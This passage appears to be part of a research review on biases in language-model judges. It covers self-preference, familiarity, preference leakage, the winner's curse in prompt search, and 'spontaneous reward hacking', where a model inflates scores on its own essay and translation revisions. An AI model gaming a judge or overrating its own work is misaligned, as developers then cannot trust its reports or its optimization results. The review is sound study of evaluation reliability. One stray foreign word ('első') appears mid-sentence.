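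This suggests another explanation for the original straight line, at least for untrained models, which is that a model could both prefer a text and claim to have written it because it judges the text to be good. But quality did not fully explain recognition. When St. Amand and colleagues estimated accuracy for two equally capable authors, 21 of 23 configurations were still above 50% in side-by-side comparisons. Models also recognized their own text better in side-by-side comparisons than when shown a single text, which may be why Pombal and colleagues found more self-preference in side-by-side comparisons. They also found that self-preference was related to a judge's ability to identify its own outputs.

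A model might also recognize its own text without favouring it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* found no excess self-preference in GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 on the original news summaries after applying its control.

### Stated authorship

A judge that cannot recognize its own text might still respond to being told which text is its own. Panickssery and colleagues tested this by labelling the summaries by source, sometimes falsely. On one of their two sets of news articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary carried their own label. Swapping the labels made no clear difference for those two models on the other set, or for Llama 2 on either set.

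*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, choose story ingredients from a shared list of 200 ready-made sentences, so that no model used its own wording. Each model made 30 selections of 20 ingredients. The same ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence and two other qualities. The choices were still distinctive enough for a simple classifier to identify the model behind a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

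Without labels, Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than other models' selections, while Qwen3.6 35B scored its own 0.90 points lower. But most judges agreed on which models had chosen well. Once the researchers accounted for this and for each judge's strictness, the average self-preference was 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 when they left out two judges that hardly varied their scores.

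The labelled test used pairs of selections that a judge had scored almost equally, one its own and one another model's. The judge saw each selection separately, once described as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model". On average, a selection scored 0.43 points higher when labelled as the judge's own, and it made no significant difference which model had actually chosen it. All ten judges shifted in this direction. Compared with their unlabelled scores, six judges both raised selections labelled as their own and lowered those labelled as another model's. GPT-5.5 only lowered those labelled as another model's.

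The effect also appeared with research proposals, after another model had rewritten them to make their style more uniform. Labelling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale but lowered its feasibility score by 0.12, so the judges were not simply more generous towards anything with that label.

Chae and colleagues treat the unlabelled result as evidence against the familiarity explanation, because a judge's own selections should be the most familiar to it. But all selections drew on the same sentences, so differences in wording had little chance to affect perplexity. The result fits equally well with judges favouring familiar wording and showing no self-preference when the wording is held constant. The label effect doesn't rule out familiarity either, since a judge can respond to both labels and familiar wording.

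The medical study seems to conflict with these results, because revealing the models' names there slightly reduced self-preference. But a name such as GPT-5.6 Sol also carries a reputation, and a model may not recognize the name as its own, whereas the phrase "your own selection" is unambiguous. A judge in a prompt-optimization loop will seldom see that phrase, but a model asked to rate its previous reply in the same chat gets the same information.

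### Shared blind spots

If a model has learned that a treaty dates from 1648, when the correct year is 1658, it will give the wrong year when answering and accept it when judging, whether the answer is its own or comes from another model with the same error. If this explains self-preference, a judge should overrate models in proportion to how similar their mistakes are to its own.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested this with a measure of similarity called CAPA. Simple agreement would be misleading, since two models that are each right 90% of the time agree on at least 81% of questions even if their errors are unrelated. CAPA subtracts the agreement to be expected from accuracy alone:

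CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would choose the same option, averaged over multiple-choice questions. Two different wrong answers count as disagreement. Suppose each question has four options and each model gives the correct one an average probability of 0.7. Unrelated models would agree on the correct option with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and on the same wrong one with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.03, so expected agreement is 0.52. If observed agreement is 0.64, CAPA is (0.64 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.25. A CAPA of zero means the models agree no more than their accuracy explains.

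The researchers used 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of hard questions in 14 subjects. Thirty-nine models answered each question twice, once by choosing an option and once in free text. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure how similar each model was to each of nine judges. The judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without seeing the correct ones. Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, even though the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

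Goel and colleagues found that every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself. The correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84, partly because accurate models deserve higher marks and also tend to resemble accurate judges. With the models' accuracy controlled for, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65, all statistically significant. The lowest was for Llama 3.3 70B, and the effect of similarity was greatest among small judges.

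These correlations compare whole models, so they do not show that judges gave the undeserved marks to the specific mistakes they shared with the models they judged. Models that make similar mistakes may also write in a similar style, which the judge would see in the free-text answers. Shared mistakes also cannot explain all self-preference. In the previous section's control, some judges still favoured their own wrong answer over a substitute that contained the same mistake, so something else in the text must have influenced them.

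### Preferences passed on through training data

A judge can also favour models that do not share its weights. Many developers train a small model on answers written by a larger one. *Preference leakage* occurs when a judge favours the small model because the judge or a related model wrote the training answers. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each write answers to 30,000 prompts, and trained copies of the same small model on each set. The large models then judged the trained small models against each other.

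For each student, the preference leakage score measures how far the win rate from its own teacher exceeds the average of the win rates from both teachers, as a percentage of that average. If its own teacher gives it a 60% win rate and the other teacher gives it 40%, the average is 50% and the score is 20%. The final score is the average for the two students. The table shows the results for Mistral 7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini as the judge becomes less closely related to the model that wrote the training answers.

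| The author of the training answers is … | Score |
|---|---|
| the judge itself | 23.6% |
| an earlier student of the judge, with the same prompts | 19.3% |
| an earlier student of the judge, with different prompts | 22.3% |
| a close relative of the judge (GPT-4o's data, judged by GPT-4 Turbo, for example) | 8.9% |
| a more distant relative (GPT-4o's data, judged by GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example) | 2.8% |

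Preferences remained almost as strong with a second generation of students, but were much weaker between related models. They also depended on which teachers' students were compared. Between students of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the score was −0.1% for Mistral and 1.7% for a larger Qwen student. Perhaps those two teachers judge text similarly, so each would favour the other's student about as much as its own.

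The judges could not reliably identify their own students' texts. When comparing two texts, GPT-4o was correct 52% of the time and Llama 3.3 30% of the time. A small classifier told the three teachers' students apart with 82% accuracy, so the texts did contain detectable differences, but the judges could not use them to identify their own students. This makes recognition an unlikely explanation for the bias.

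Li and colleagues then had another model rewrite the answers while preserving their meaning. For students of GPT-4o and Gemini, neutralizing the style reduced the score from 17.5% to 9.0%, and neutralizing the format reduced it to 9.8%. Changing individual words reduced it less. This supports a version of the familiarity account in which judges respond more to sentence rhythm and layout than to vocabulary. But about half of the bias remained, which could come from the content or from style that the rewriting did not remove.

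### Two answers from the same weights

Suppose the judge and the responder share weights, and the judge compares two replies to the café owner from the first section, written under different prompts. If the judge gives a bonus to text it recognizes as its own, both replies can receive it, so neither gains an advantage. The bonus could still affect the comparison if one prompt makes the responder write so unusually that the judge recognizes only the other reply. Labels also make no difference when both replies carry the same one, but they matter if, say, one reply appears as the judge's previous turn in a chat and the other as text pasted in by a user.

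Even when replies come from the same weights, a judge that does not see the prompts they were written under will find some more predictable than others. If the model usually opens with encouragement, a reply that opens by mentioning the two cafés that have just closed may have a higher perplexity. A judge that rewards predictable text could then score the more candid reply lower, and a search guided by its scores would tend towards prompts that bring out the model's habitual style.

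Shared blind spots can also lead a judge to prefer the worse answer. One prompt might let the responder answer the question about the treaty from memory, while another has it consult a document that gives the correct year. If the judge remembers the same wrong year and can't see the document, it will prefer the answer from memory, and so the worse prompt. If neither prompt corrects the mistake, the judge misses it in both answers and the comparison is unaffected.

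None of the experiments above compared answers that one unchanged model had written under competing prompts. Li and colleagues came closest in a variation that put four of a teacher's answers into the student's prompt instead of training the student on thousands. The preference leakage score was then −2.7%, so the teachers did not favour their own students. But they sampled those four examples without considering the judge's scores, whereas an optimizer keeps the prompts that the judge scores highest.

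## When does a judge's bias change which prompt wins?

A judge's bias toward its own answers can change which prompt wins only if it raises some prompts' scores more than others'. Most measurements of self-preference compare a judge's own answers with other models' answers, but in prompt optimization the same model answers under every candidate prompt. If that model is also the judge, its bias may raise all the scores equally and leave the ranking unchanged. Even a strongly biased judge could therefore pick the right prompt every time, while a slightly biased one could pick the wrong prompt if it favors the answers from some prompts over others.

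### The parts of a score

Write S(p) for the average score of the answers that prompt p produces on the test messages. Then

S(p) = Q(p) + b + d(p) + e.

Q(p) is the true average quality of the answers, on the same scale as the score. The *constant bias* b shifts every candidate's score by the same amount, and can be negative because some judges mark their own outputs down. The *prompt-dependent bias* d(p) is the additional bias specific to prompt p. The noise e is the chance error from which messages were in the test set, which answers the responder gave, and how the judge marked them. It differs from prompt to prompt.

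An optimizer keeps the prompt with the higher score, so only differences count:

S(A) − S(B) = [Q(A) − Q(B)] + [d(A) − d(B)] + [e(A) − e(B)].

The constant bias cancels out. It also cancels out when the judge sees both answers and picks the better one, because the bias adds the same amount to both sides.

In a constructed example, prompt A tells the candid but kind assistant to open with encouragement, and prompt B tells it to name the most serious weakness early. B's replies are better, and there is no noise.

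| | Prompt A | Prompt B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 0.70 | 0.74 | B |
| Score with b = 0.08 | 0.78 | 0.82 | B |
| Score with b = 0.08, and d = 0.06 for A alone | 0.84 | 0.82 | A |

In the last row, the developer keeps A, thinking it is 0.02 better when it is 0.04 worse. Changing b to 0.02 or −0.20 would not change which prompt wins. A wins whenever its extra bias exceeds the quality gap of 0.04.

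The gap in quality between a prompt and its rewrites tends to be small once the prompt is reasonably good. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had a small Qwen model refine an instruction that already worked well for sorting bank customers' questions. About 45% of the rewrites helped, but only 5% helped by more than 2 percentage points. A judge's bias that differed by 3 points between prompts would outweigh nearly all of those improvements.

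Familiar wording and shared blind spots could both produce this kind of bias, which can be much larger than 3 points. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system in which a rewritten prompt adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary. The judge's pass rate for the reasoning in the answers rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system identified defects no more precisely than before. Any judge that consistently favors certain vocabulary could make this mistake, whether or not it shares weights with the responder.

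### Judges that treat every prompt alike

Real judges don't usually add a fixed amount to each score. A judge that only passes or fails answers will pass some bad ones and fail some good ones. If it passes a share t of the good answers and a share f of the bad ones, then a prompt whose answers are good with frequency Q has

pass rate = f + (t − f) × Q.

With t = 0.9 and f = 0.3, prompt A in the example scores 72% and prompt B 74.4%. B's lead shrinks from 4 points to 2.4, but B still wins. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that, with unlimited data, pass-or-fail scores recover the true ranking if the judge does better than chance and its error rates are the same for every candidate. But if A's bad answers sound familiar to the judge and it passes 40% of them instead of 30%, A's score rises to 75% and A wins.

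Vossler and colleagues also showed that the guarantee fails for scales with three or more levels. Suppose answers deserve a 1, 2 or 3, and a harsh judge marks every 2 down to a 1. A prompt whose answers all deserve a 2 then averages 1. It loses to a prompt with 60% of its answers deserving a 1 and 40% a 3, which still gets its true average of 1.8. The judge treated every answer by the same rule, but only the első prompt had answers that the rule marked down. A developer who scores replies from 1 to 5 therefore can't assume that a consistent judge shifts every prompt's average by the same amount. In tests on five benchmarks, the rankings Vossler and colleagues got from judges were robust to different assumptions about judge quality on some, including a set of news summaries, but not on others, including a set of hard mathematics problems.

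A lack of competence can also look like prompt-dependent bias. A judge that notices only half of every difference in quality scores weak prompts too high and strong prompts too low. This preserves their order, but the smaller gaps make it easier for noise or another bias to reverse it. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, found this compression on two of four sets of English school essays, where all 11 judges were harsher towards strong essays than towards weak ones, relative to a human marker. A third set showed no such pattern, and the fourth showed the reverse.

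In some applied work, a constant bias would cancel because the same model writes and judges all the answers being compared. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (Levy, Shlomov and Choshen, 2026) compared ways of building systems that look up documents before answering. GPT-5.1 wrote the answers for every configuration and also judged whether they stuck to the documents. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged instead, the scores shifted but the four main configurations kept their order, so the paper based its main claims on rankings and treated the scores as approximate. This supports the cancellation argument, but only for four quite different systems, which vary mainly in what text the model reads before answering. Candidate prompts often differ in how they tell the model to write, so a judge's style preferences are more likely to favor one prompt over another.

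### The winner of a search

Keeping the highest-scoring of many prompts favours those with a high d as well as those with a high Q.

Suppose 20 candidates have true qualities with a standard deviation of 0.03 and prompt-dependent biases with a standard deviation of 0.04. Both are normally distributed and independent of each other, and there is no noise. Variances of independent quantities add, so the standard deviation of the scores is √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner should score about 1.87 × 0.05 = 0.093 above the average candidate.

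To find how much of this is real, predict a prompt's quality from its score. The best prediction rises with the score at a rate of Cov(Q, S)/Var(S). Because S is Q plus an independent bias and a constant, Cov(Q, S) is simply Var(Q), which gives

real share = Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(d)) = 0.0009 / 0.0025 = 36%.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) contains the same formula for a reward model with independent errors. The winner leads by 0.093, of which about 0.034 is better quality and 0.060 is bias.

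The search still helped, because picking with the biased judge gives 60% of the 0.056 improvement over the average prompt that a perfect judge would have given. This is true even though the judge's biases vary more than the prompts' true qualities do. With 100 candidates, the winner would score about 0.125 above average, of which 0.045 would be real. The real share of the lead stays at 36%, but the overstatement grows from 0.060 to 0.080.

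However, a candidate can be better than the average candidate and still be worse than the starting prompt. In Hu and Tang's experiments, the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but after that only 4 to 39% of rewrites improved on the prompt they were meant to replace. If the 20 candidates are on average 0.05 worse than the current prompt, and the current prompt has no special bias, the winner appears to be 0.043 better than the current prompt but is actually 0.016 worse.

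### Noise and repeated judging

Even an unbiased judge overstates the winner's quality, because the highest score tends to belong to a lucky candidate. This *selection error*, also called the winner's curse, comes from e.

Hu and Tang measured score inflation without a judge. Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for tasks such as sorting questions by type, and a program compared the answers with labels, so neither b nor d was present. When the loop chose prompts on 16 test items, the final prompt's score exceeded its accuracy on 600 held-out items by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256 items, the excess was 1 to 5 points. Scores were also inflated with GEPA, which used a larger Qwen model to write the prompts. With 16 validation items, GEPA appeared to improve a question-sorting prompt by 38.8 points, but the real gain was 19.2.

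Language-model judges add noise of their own. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini score answers to 29 questions 50 times. Differences between repeated scores for the same question accounted for 44.7% of the total variance. Averaging repeated verdicts reduces this noise. Suppose that in the 20-candidate example, scoring each answer once adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to a prompt's average score:

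| Verdicts per answer | Winner's lead in score | Real part | Real share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.132 | 0.024 | 18% |
| 10 | 0.098 | 0.032 | 33% |
| Unlimited | 0.093 | 0.034 | 36% |

More verdicts help to find a better prompt, although its reported lead gets smaller. The real share of that lead still cannot rise above 36%, because the judge repeats its prompt-dependent bias in every verdict. Sunkavalli found the same limit with essays, where repeated scoring made judges consistent but left them less accurate than a second trained human marker on most of the sets. On a set of Portuguese essays, the judges' disagreements about particular essays made up 14.3% of the variance in scores, almost twice the 7.8% from rescoring. Many such disagreements would average out over a varied set of test messages, but not if a prompt gave every reply a feature that the judge overrates.

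In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, three judges' scores for the same answer had a standard deviation two to four times as large as that of ten scores from a single judge. Part of that spread is harmless here because one judge may be stricter than another, and a difference in strictness belongs in b. On one measure, for example, Mistral Large 3 and GPT-4o mini differed by 0.075 points on average.

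Different kinds of noise also need different remedies. Scoring the same answer several times averages out the judge's randomness. Averaging out the responder's randomness requires new answers, and detecting a prompt that only suited the old messages requires new messages. None of these steps removes d if the same judge does the scoring.

Once a prompt has won through luck or bias, it can be hard to replace. Suppose prompt A from the first example is now the current prompt, with a score of 0.84. A new prompt C with a quality of 0.75 and no extra bias scores 0.83, so the optimizer rejects it, although its quality is 0.05 higher than A's. Hu and Tang suspect that lucky scores have a similar effect, which they call lock-in, but their experiments did not isolate it. Retesting on new messages would tend to correct a lucky score but not the judge's bias toward A.

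### Rare errors and dependent errors

The 36% share depends on quality and bias being independent and normally distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) examines what happens when these assumptions fail. With normal errors, stricter selection on a flawed measure keeps finding better candidates. But if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme quality, the highest-scoring candidates can be worse than those just below them.

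A rare trick could put a prompt search in this situation. Suppose one proposal in 100 contains an instruction that lowers quality by 0.10 but raises the judge's error by 0.30. Such a prompt scores 0.20 above average and will almost always win if it turns up. The chance that at least one turns up is 18% among 20 candidates and 87% among 200. If the other candidates behave as in the example above, going from 20 to 200 candidates lowers the average real improvement from about +0.01 to −0.08, while the average winning score rises.

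Real optimization can follow this pattern. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a separate "gold" reward model stood in for true quality, and its score first rose and then fell as optimization continued. Independent normal errors could not have caused the fall, because with such errors a higher value of the score being optimized always means higher expected quality.

The correlation between a prompt's quality (Q) and the judge's bias (d) matters even without rare tricks. If bias tends to be highest for low-quality prompts, quality and bias partly offset each other in the score. With the standard deviations from the 20-candidate example, a correlation of −0.75 removes the real improvement entirely, although the winner still scores 0.049 above average. With a stronger negative correlation, the winner is worse than the average candidate in real quality.

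### An optimizer with the judge's tastes

So far the optimizer has only supplied candidates. If it shares weights with the judge, it might also affect how the candidates' biases are distributed. The following is a hypothesis, and the effect could go in several directions.

An optimizer that writes in a style the judge favors could widen the spread of d by proposing some prompts that fit that style very closely. If the standard deviation of d rises from 0.04 to 0.06 and everything else stays the same, the winner's lead in score grows from 0.093 to 0.125, but the real part of that lead shrinks from 0.034 to 0.025. Someone comparing the two optimizers by their final scores would choose the one with the wider spread, even though its winning prompt is a smaller real improvement.

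The optimizer could also give all of its proposals about the same advantage. That advantage would cancel when the judge compares two proposals, but not when it compares a proposal with the starting prompt, which a person may have written. Even in the first round, part of the measured improvement would then come from this advantage rather than from a better prompt.

The judge's bias would do more harm if it depended on the prompt's quality. This could happen if the optimizer and the judge both misread "kind" as "full of praise". If the extra praise replaced criticism, the most overrated prompts would also be the least candid.

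But shared tastes could also make d vary less between proposals. If all the proposals suit the judge equally well, quality accounts for more of the difference in their scores. A researcher could test which effect is larger by swapping the optimizer, keeping the responder and the judge fixed, and measuring every candidate's quality with a trusted outside score.

### Weights, selection and prompts

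Wahi compares three ways a developer can optimize against a judge: training the model's weights, selecting among answers from an unchanged model, and revising the prompt. The simplest form of selection is *best-of-n*, in which the model writes n answers and the software returns the one with the highest score. All three methods change which answers users get and can exploit the same error in the judge.

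Wahi defines the *proxy gap* as the average score of the answers minus their average true quality. Without noise, a prompt's proxy gap is b + d(p), so a large gap is harmless if it is all b. Wahi makes the same point about a judge that adds a constant to every answer's true score, which ranks answers exactly as the true score would. Wahi suggests also reporting how much the gap has grown since the start, to distinguish an initial error from one that optimization has amplified. For prompts, this growth is d(p) minus the d of the starting prompt, because b cancels again.

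It would be convenient if a developer could limit the damage by keeping the optimized system close to the original. The usual measure of closeness is the KL divergence, which is zero when two systems give every answer the same probability and grows as their probabilities diverge. If the judge's errors on individual answers span a range of width M, then

change in the proxy gap ≤ M × √(KL divergence / 2).

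This is an upper limit, and Wahi warns against ranking systems' vulnerability by distance alone. In a counterexample, three possible answers start out equally likely and are all worth nothing, but the judge gives the second a score of 1. One method can shift the probabilities to 70%, 15% and 15%, a KL divergence of 0.280. Another can only shift them to 33%, 40% and 27%, a divergence of 0.013. The larger shift lowers the proxy gap from 0.33 to 0.15 because it moves probability away from the overrated answer, while the smaller one raises the gap to 0.40.

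Wahi also calculates what three simple mathematical stand-ins for training, selection and prompting would do with five possible answers. The calculation uses invented distributions and no language model.

| Answer | Initial probability | True quality | Judge that overrates rare answers | Judge that overrates the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
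| 3 | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Average quality starts at 0.31. When the judge overrates rare answers, best-of-n first raises it to about 0.68, as answer 3 becomes more common. As n grows further, quality falls towards 0.10, because answer 5 eventually appears in almost every batch and wins. The stand-in for prompting can only shift the probabilities in a limited way, so it never settles on answer 5 and ends at a quality of 0.60.

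That restriction gives no protection when the judge overrates the most common answer. The stand-in for prompting then raises the average score from 0.75 to 0.87, while average quality falls from 0.31 to 0.04. This case is more worrying when the judge shares weights with the responder. If such a judge favours familiar text, its errors will mostly affect answers the responder already tends to give, and even a modest change to the prompt could make those answers more frequent.

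Limiting the number of edits to a prompt would not give the same guarantee as limiting the KL divergence, because a one-line instruction can change far more of a model's answers than a long addition. Prompts do have the advantage that a person can read them and notice, for example, a new instruction to use phrases the judge scores highly.

### Decisions that depend on the constant bias

The constant bias cancels only while the same judge compares prompts for the same responder. Several common decisions fall outside that condition.

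A judge's bias matters when a prompt has to reach a pass mark. If the developer will release the assistant only once it scores 0.80, prompt B from the first example passes with 0.82, although its true quality is 0.74. A harsh judge causes the opposite error, failing work that should pass. Sunkavalli applied a pass mark of 600 out of 1,000 to the Portuguese essays. With Amazon's Nova Lite as the judge, 56% of all essays failed although the human score was a pass. Correcting the average difference between the judge's and human scores, using 100 human-scored essays, cut this to 10%, but another 16% of essays then passed when they should have failed, so part of the judge's error evidently varied between essays.

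The same problem affects a rule that stops the search at a target score. A rule that stops when scores no longer rise is unaffected by b, but Wahi points out that true quality may start to decline before the score levels off. Both rules also depend on the judge staying the same. When Sunkavalli switched from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6, scores for the same essays fell by 133 points out of 1,000. If a switch like this happened during a search, every new prompt would look worse than the old ones unless the developer rescored the old ones.

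Claims about absolute quality are off by the full bias b. The claim that B is 0.04 better than A can be accurate even if the claim that B's replies deserve a score of 0.82 is misleading.

Choosing a responder is riskier still, because a judge may have a different bias towards each one. *CyclicJudge* (2026) reports that three different models came first on MT-Bench depending on which of five judges was used. A Qwen model tied for first when it judged itself but came last by consensus. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) tests answers to questions that the supplied documents only partly cover. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.10 higher than a Llama model when Haiku was the judge. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the judge, Haiku scored 0.02 lower, a difference too small to tell the two apart. Haiku's earlier lead was barely statistically significant, and Haiku's general leniency as a judge could explain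 part of the change. A developer who optimizes a prompt for each of two responders and lets one of them judge the final comparison would face the same uncertainty.

Finally, when the judge compares the responder's answers with human-written ones, b is added to only one side. Suppose a counsellor's replies to the test messages have a true quality of 0.78, which is higher than B's. A judge that adds 0.08 to the responder's answers alone will still prefer B. The same can happen within a prompt search. One candidate might tell the assistant to send a fixed, human-written reply to any message that mentions self-harm, while the others let it write its own. The judge's preference for the responder's text would then raise some prompts' scores more than others', so the bias would depend on the prompt instead of being constant.

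## What happens when one model revises and scores its own work repeatedly?

In the previous section's calculations, each prompt's bias was fixed and the search chose among prompts. If a model revises its own work over several rounds while its earlier drafts and verdicts stay in its context, the judge's error could also change. Researchers have mostly tested this by revising answers or training models, not by rewriting prompts, so how far a result applies to prompt optimization depends on what the loop changed.

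### Five rounds of essay editing

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, ran the early experiment that comes closest to testing this worry. One model acted as both author and judge of college application essays. The essays changed from round to round, but the model's weights and the instructions for each role did not.

The researchers started with 23 essays written by people. In each of five rounds, the judge wrote feedback on the current essay and scored it from 1 to 10, both overall and on conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, details and style. The author then rewrote the essay using the feedback and scores. The author and the judge each saw either one or three previous rounds, which made four settings and 92 sequences of essays for each of two models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Three people graded each essay with the same rubric, and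 nobody graded two essays from the same sequence.

GPT-3.5 and the human graders gave the original essays similar scores. GPT-3.5's scores then rose well above the human scores and levelled off, while the human scores fell in the last round. Both kept rising only on the conventions criterion. On the other criteria, the human scores either stalled after one revision or fell in the later rounds.

Pan and colleagues published a sequence in which GPT-3.5 repeatedly revised and scored an essay about a student who learns to lead a choral speaking team. The first rewrite mostly paraphrased the essay. "I felt a shadow enveloping me" became "an overwhelming sense of disappointment lingered within me", yet the score for details rose from 5 to 8. The next revision responded to feedback about how the experience had shaped the student's leadership style. It reworded the opening and added two sentences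 at the end, starting with "This experience shaped my understanding of leadership", and the score for depth rose from 7 to 9. The following round left the essay unchanged, but the score for depth fell to 8 and the score for details fell from 9 to 7. Some of the apparent progress was therefore no larger than the variation in scores for the same text.

GPT-4 showed less of this. Its scores were higher than the human ones for the middle versions, but the human scores also rose towards the end, so the revisions seem to have helped. Pan and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be less susceptible, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

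### The same weights without the history

Pan and colleagues also had the same model score each essay in a separate call that did not include the history or affect later drafts. GPT-3.5's scores then stayed close to the human scores, so shared weights alone did not produce the inflation.

The gap between the judge's scores and human scores also depended on how much history each role saw. When author and judge saw the same number of previous rounds, the judge's scores were clearly higher than the human ones, and the gap was larger with three rounds than with one. When one role saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Length alone can't explain this, because the gap was clear even when each role saw only one round, which is less total history than in the mismatched case. The researchers suggest that as the shared dialogue grows, the instructions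 that distinguish the two roles make up less of the model's input, and author and judge start to misread the rubric in the same way.

That explanation is untested, and the evidence for it is thin. Each setting had only 23 starting essays, so a gap that isn't statistically significant could still be large. The study also never used different models as author and judge, so its results don't show how much sharing weights contributed. A judge from another company might have inflated its scores just as much after reading the same dialogue, or hardly at all.

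In prompt optimization, the judge usually scores each answer in a fresh call, much like the control judge whose scores stayed close to the human graders' scores. This is only partly reassuring, because the control judge never influenced the revisions. The author followed feedback from the judge that saw the history. If a loop kept whatever the control judge scored highest, it would also select for that judge's errors.

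### Keeping only revisions that score higher

In the essay loop, every rewrite replaced the previous one. *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) kept a revision only if the model scored it higher than the version before, which is closer to what a prompt optimizer does. Both loops changed only the answers. In the second, the model saw only the previous step's output or feedback, so a long shared history can't explain the results.

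They measured self-bias as the previous section's proxy gap: the model's average score for its own outputs minus their average true quality. Six models, including GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 2 7B, translated sentences into English from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo. A perfect translation scored 0, and each minor error subtracted 1 point and each major error 5, down to a minimum of −25. Some of the models also solved mathematics problems and wrote texts that had to include about 30 given words. Over ten rounds, self-bias grew on all three tasks.

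In one example, the correct translation of a Yoruba sentence was about "4-month-old mice that are non-diabetic that used to be diabetic". GPT-4 first wrote of "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes", which both it and a human rater scored −11. After two revisions, it wrote "four non-diabetic rats that have developed diabetes". The human rater still scored this −11, but GPT-4 gave it a perfect 0.

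For most translations, the measure of true quality was BLEURT, a program that compares a translation with a reference version. BLEURT may mark down a good translation that is worded differently, so if revisions moved away from the reference wording, the measured bias would grow more than the actual bias. As a check, one graduate student rated 50 Yoruba translations per model before the revisions and after ten rounds. The ratings showed no measurable improvement, and the bias increased from 8.1 to 14.6 points for GPT-4, from 9.6 to 17.6 for Gemini and from 19.6 to 21.9 for GPT-3.5.

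Picking the highest-scoring version would make the measured bias grow somewhat even with an unbiased judge. Suppose a translation never really improves and each score has random noise with a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest of 11 scores, one for the original and ten for revisions, is then about 1.59 × 3 = 4.8 points too high on average. Xu and colleagues' comparison doesn't separate this selection error from a growing preference for the model's own text. The same problem affects their finding that bias rises when a model picks the best of more samples, from 8.8 points with one sample to 20.9 with 32 for Llama 2 7B.

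In another of their experiments, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini paraphrased a different system's translations without being asked to improve them. Quality fell according to BLEURT, but the models treated their paraphrases as improvements. This fits the earlier evidence that judges favour familiar wording, and suggests that a model can mistake a change towards its own style for an improvement, even when it is comparing two versions of the same sentence.

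The revisions did make the text more fluent. On the word-inclusion task, the share of GPT-3.5's texts that used all the required words rose from about 2% to about 20% by the fifth round. The models could also correct their translations when the feedback was accurate. For example, GPT-4 arrived at "4-month-old mice that are non-diabetic that were diabetic" after two revisions with feedback from a program that could access the reference translation.

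### Errors that repeated scoring leaves in place

A developer could try to remove lucky scores by having the model score each version more times. In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026) tested how much this helps when a model chooses among its own answers. Two small models, Qwen3.5 4B and gpt-oss-20b, each wrote 128 solutions to every problem in sets of mathematics, programming and puzzle problems, and then scored them. The models' weights did not change, and the researchers knew which solutions were correct.

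Take one correct and one incorrect solution, and let p be the probability that the judge scores the incorrect one at least as high. The researchers split this error into two parts:

p = p² + p(1 − p).

The first part is squared bias. The second is variance, which disappears once the judge always orders the pair the same way, even if that order is wrong. Suppose a judge gets one pair wrong in 30% of single verdicts and another pair wrong in 70%. Taking the majority of 25 independent verdicts would lower the error rate to about 2% for the first pair but raise it to about 98% for the second.

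In the experiments, variance generally fell as the models did more judging, while bias fell at first and then levelled off. Extrapolating the trend, Buvanesh and colleagues estimate that bias would make up 91 to 99% of the remaining error. Even with their best scoring method, the models picked a correct solution 14.3 percentage points less often than one was present among the 128 solutions. This bias includes simple inability to spot a mistake, so it does not measure self-preference.

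The effect of such errors depends on how the loop uses the scores. If the model picks a winner once, a bad ranking spoils only that choice. If it scores unfinished solutions and extends only the best, it can't recover a good one that it dropped early. A prompt search that builds each new prompt on the previous winner has the same weakness, although averaging scores over many answers reduces it.

### Judges that see earlier scores

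GPT-3.5's essay scores might also have risen because the judge could see the scores it had given before. This could cause *anchoring*, the tendency to let a number seen beforehand pull a later estimate towards it. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested for this. Eight judges scored 20 texts from 0 to 5, and the texts were never revised. In one condition, the judge also saw an attempt number, a note that the text was a revision, and a supposed previous score, which the researchers had drawn at random from below the pass mark of 4.

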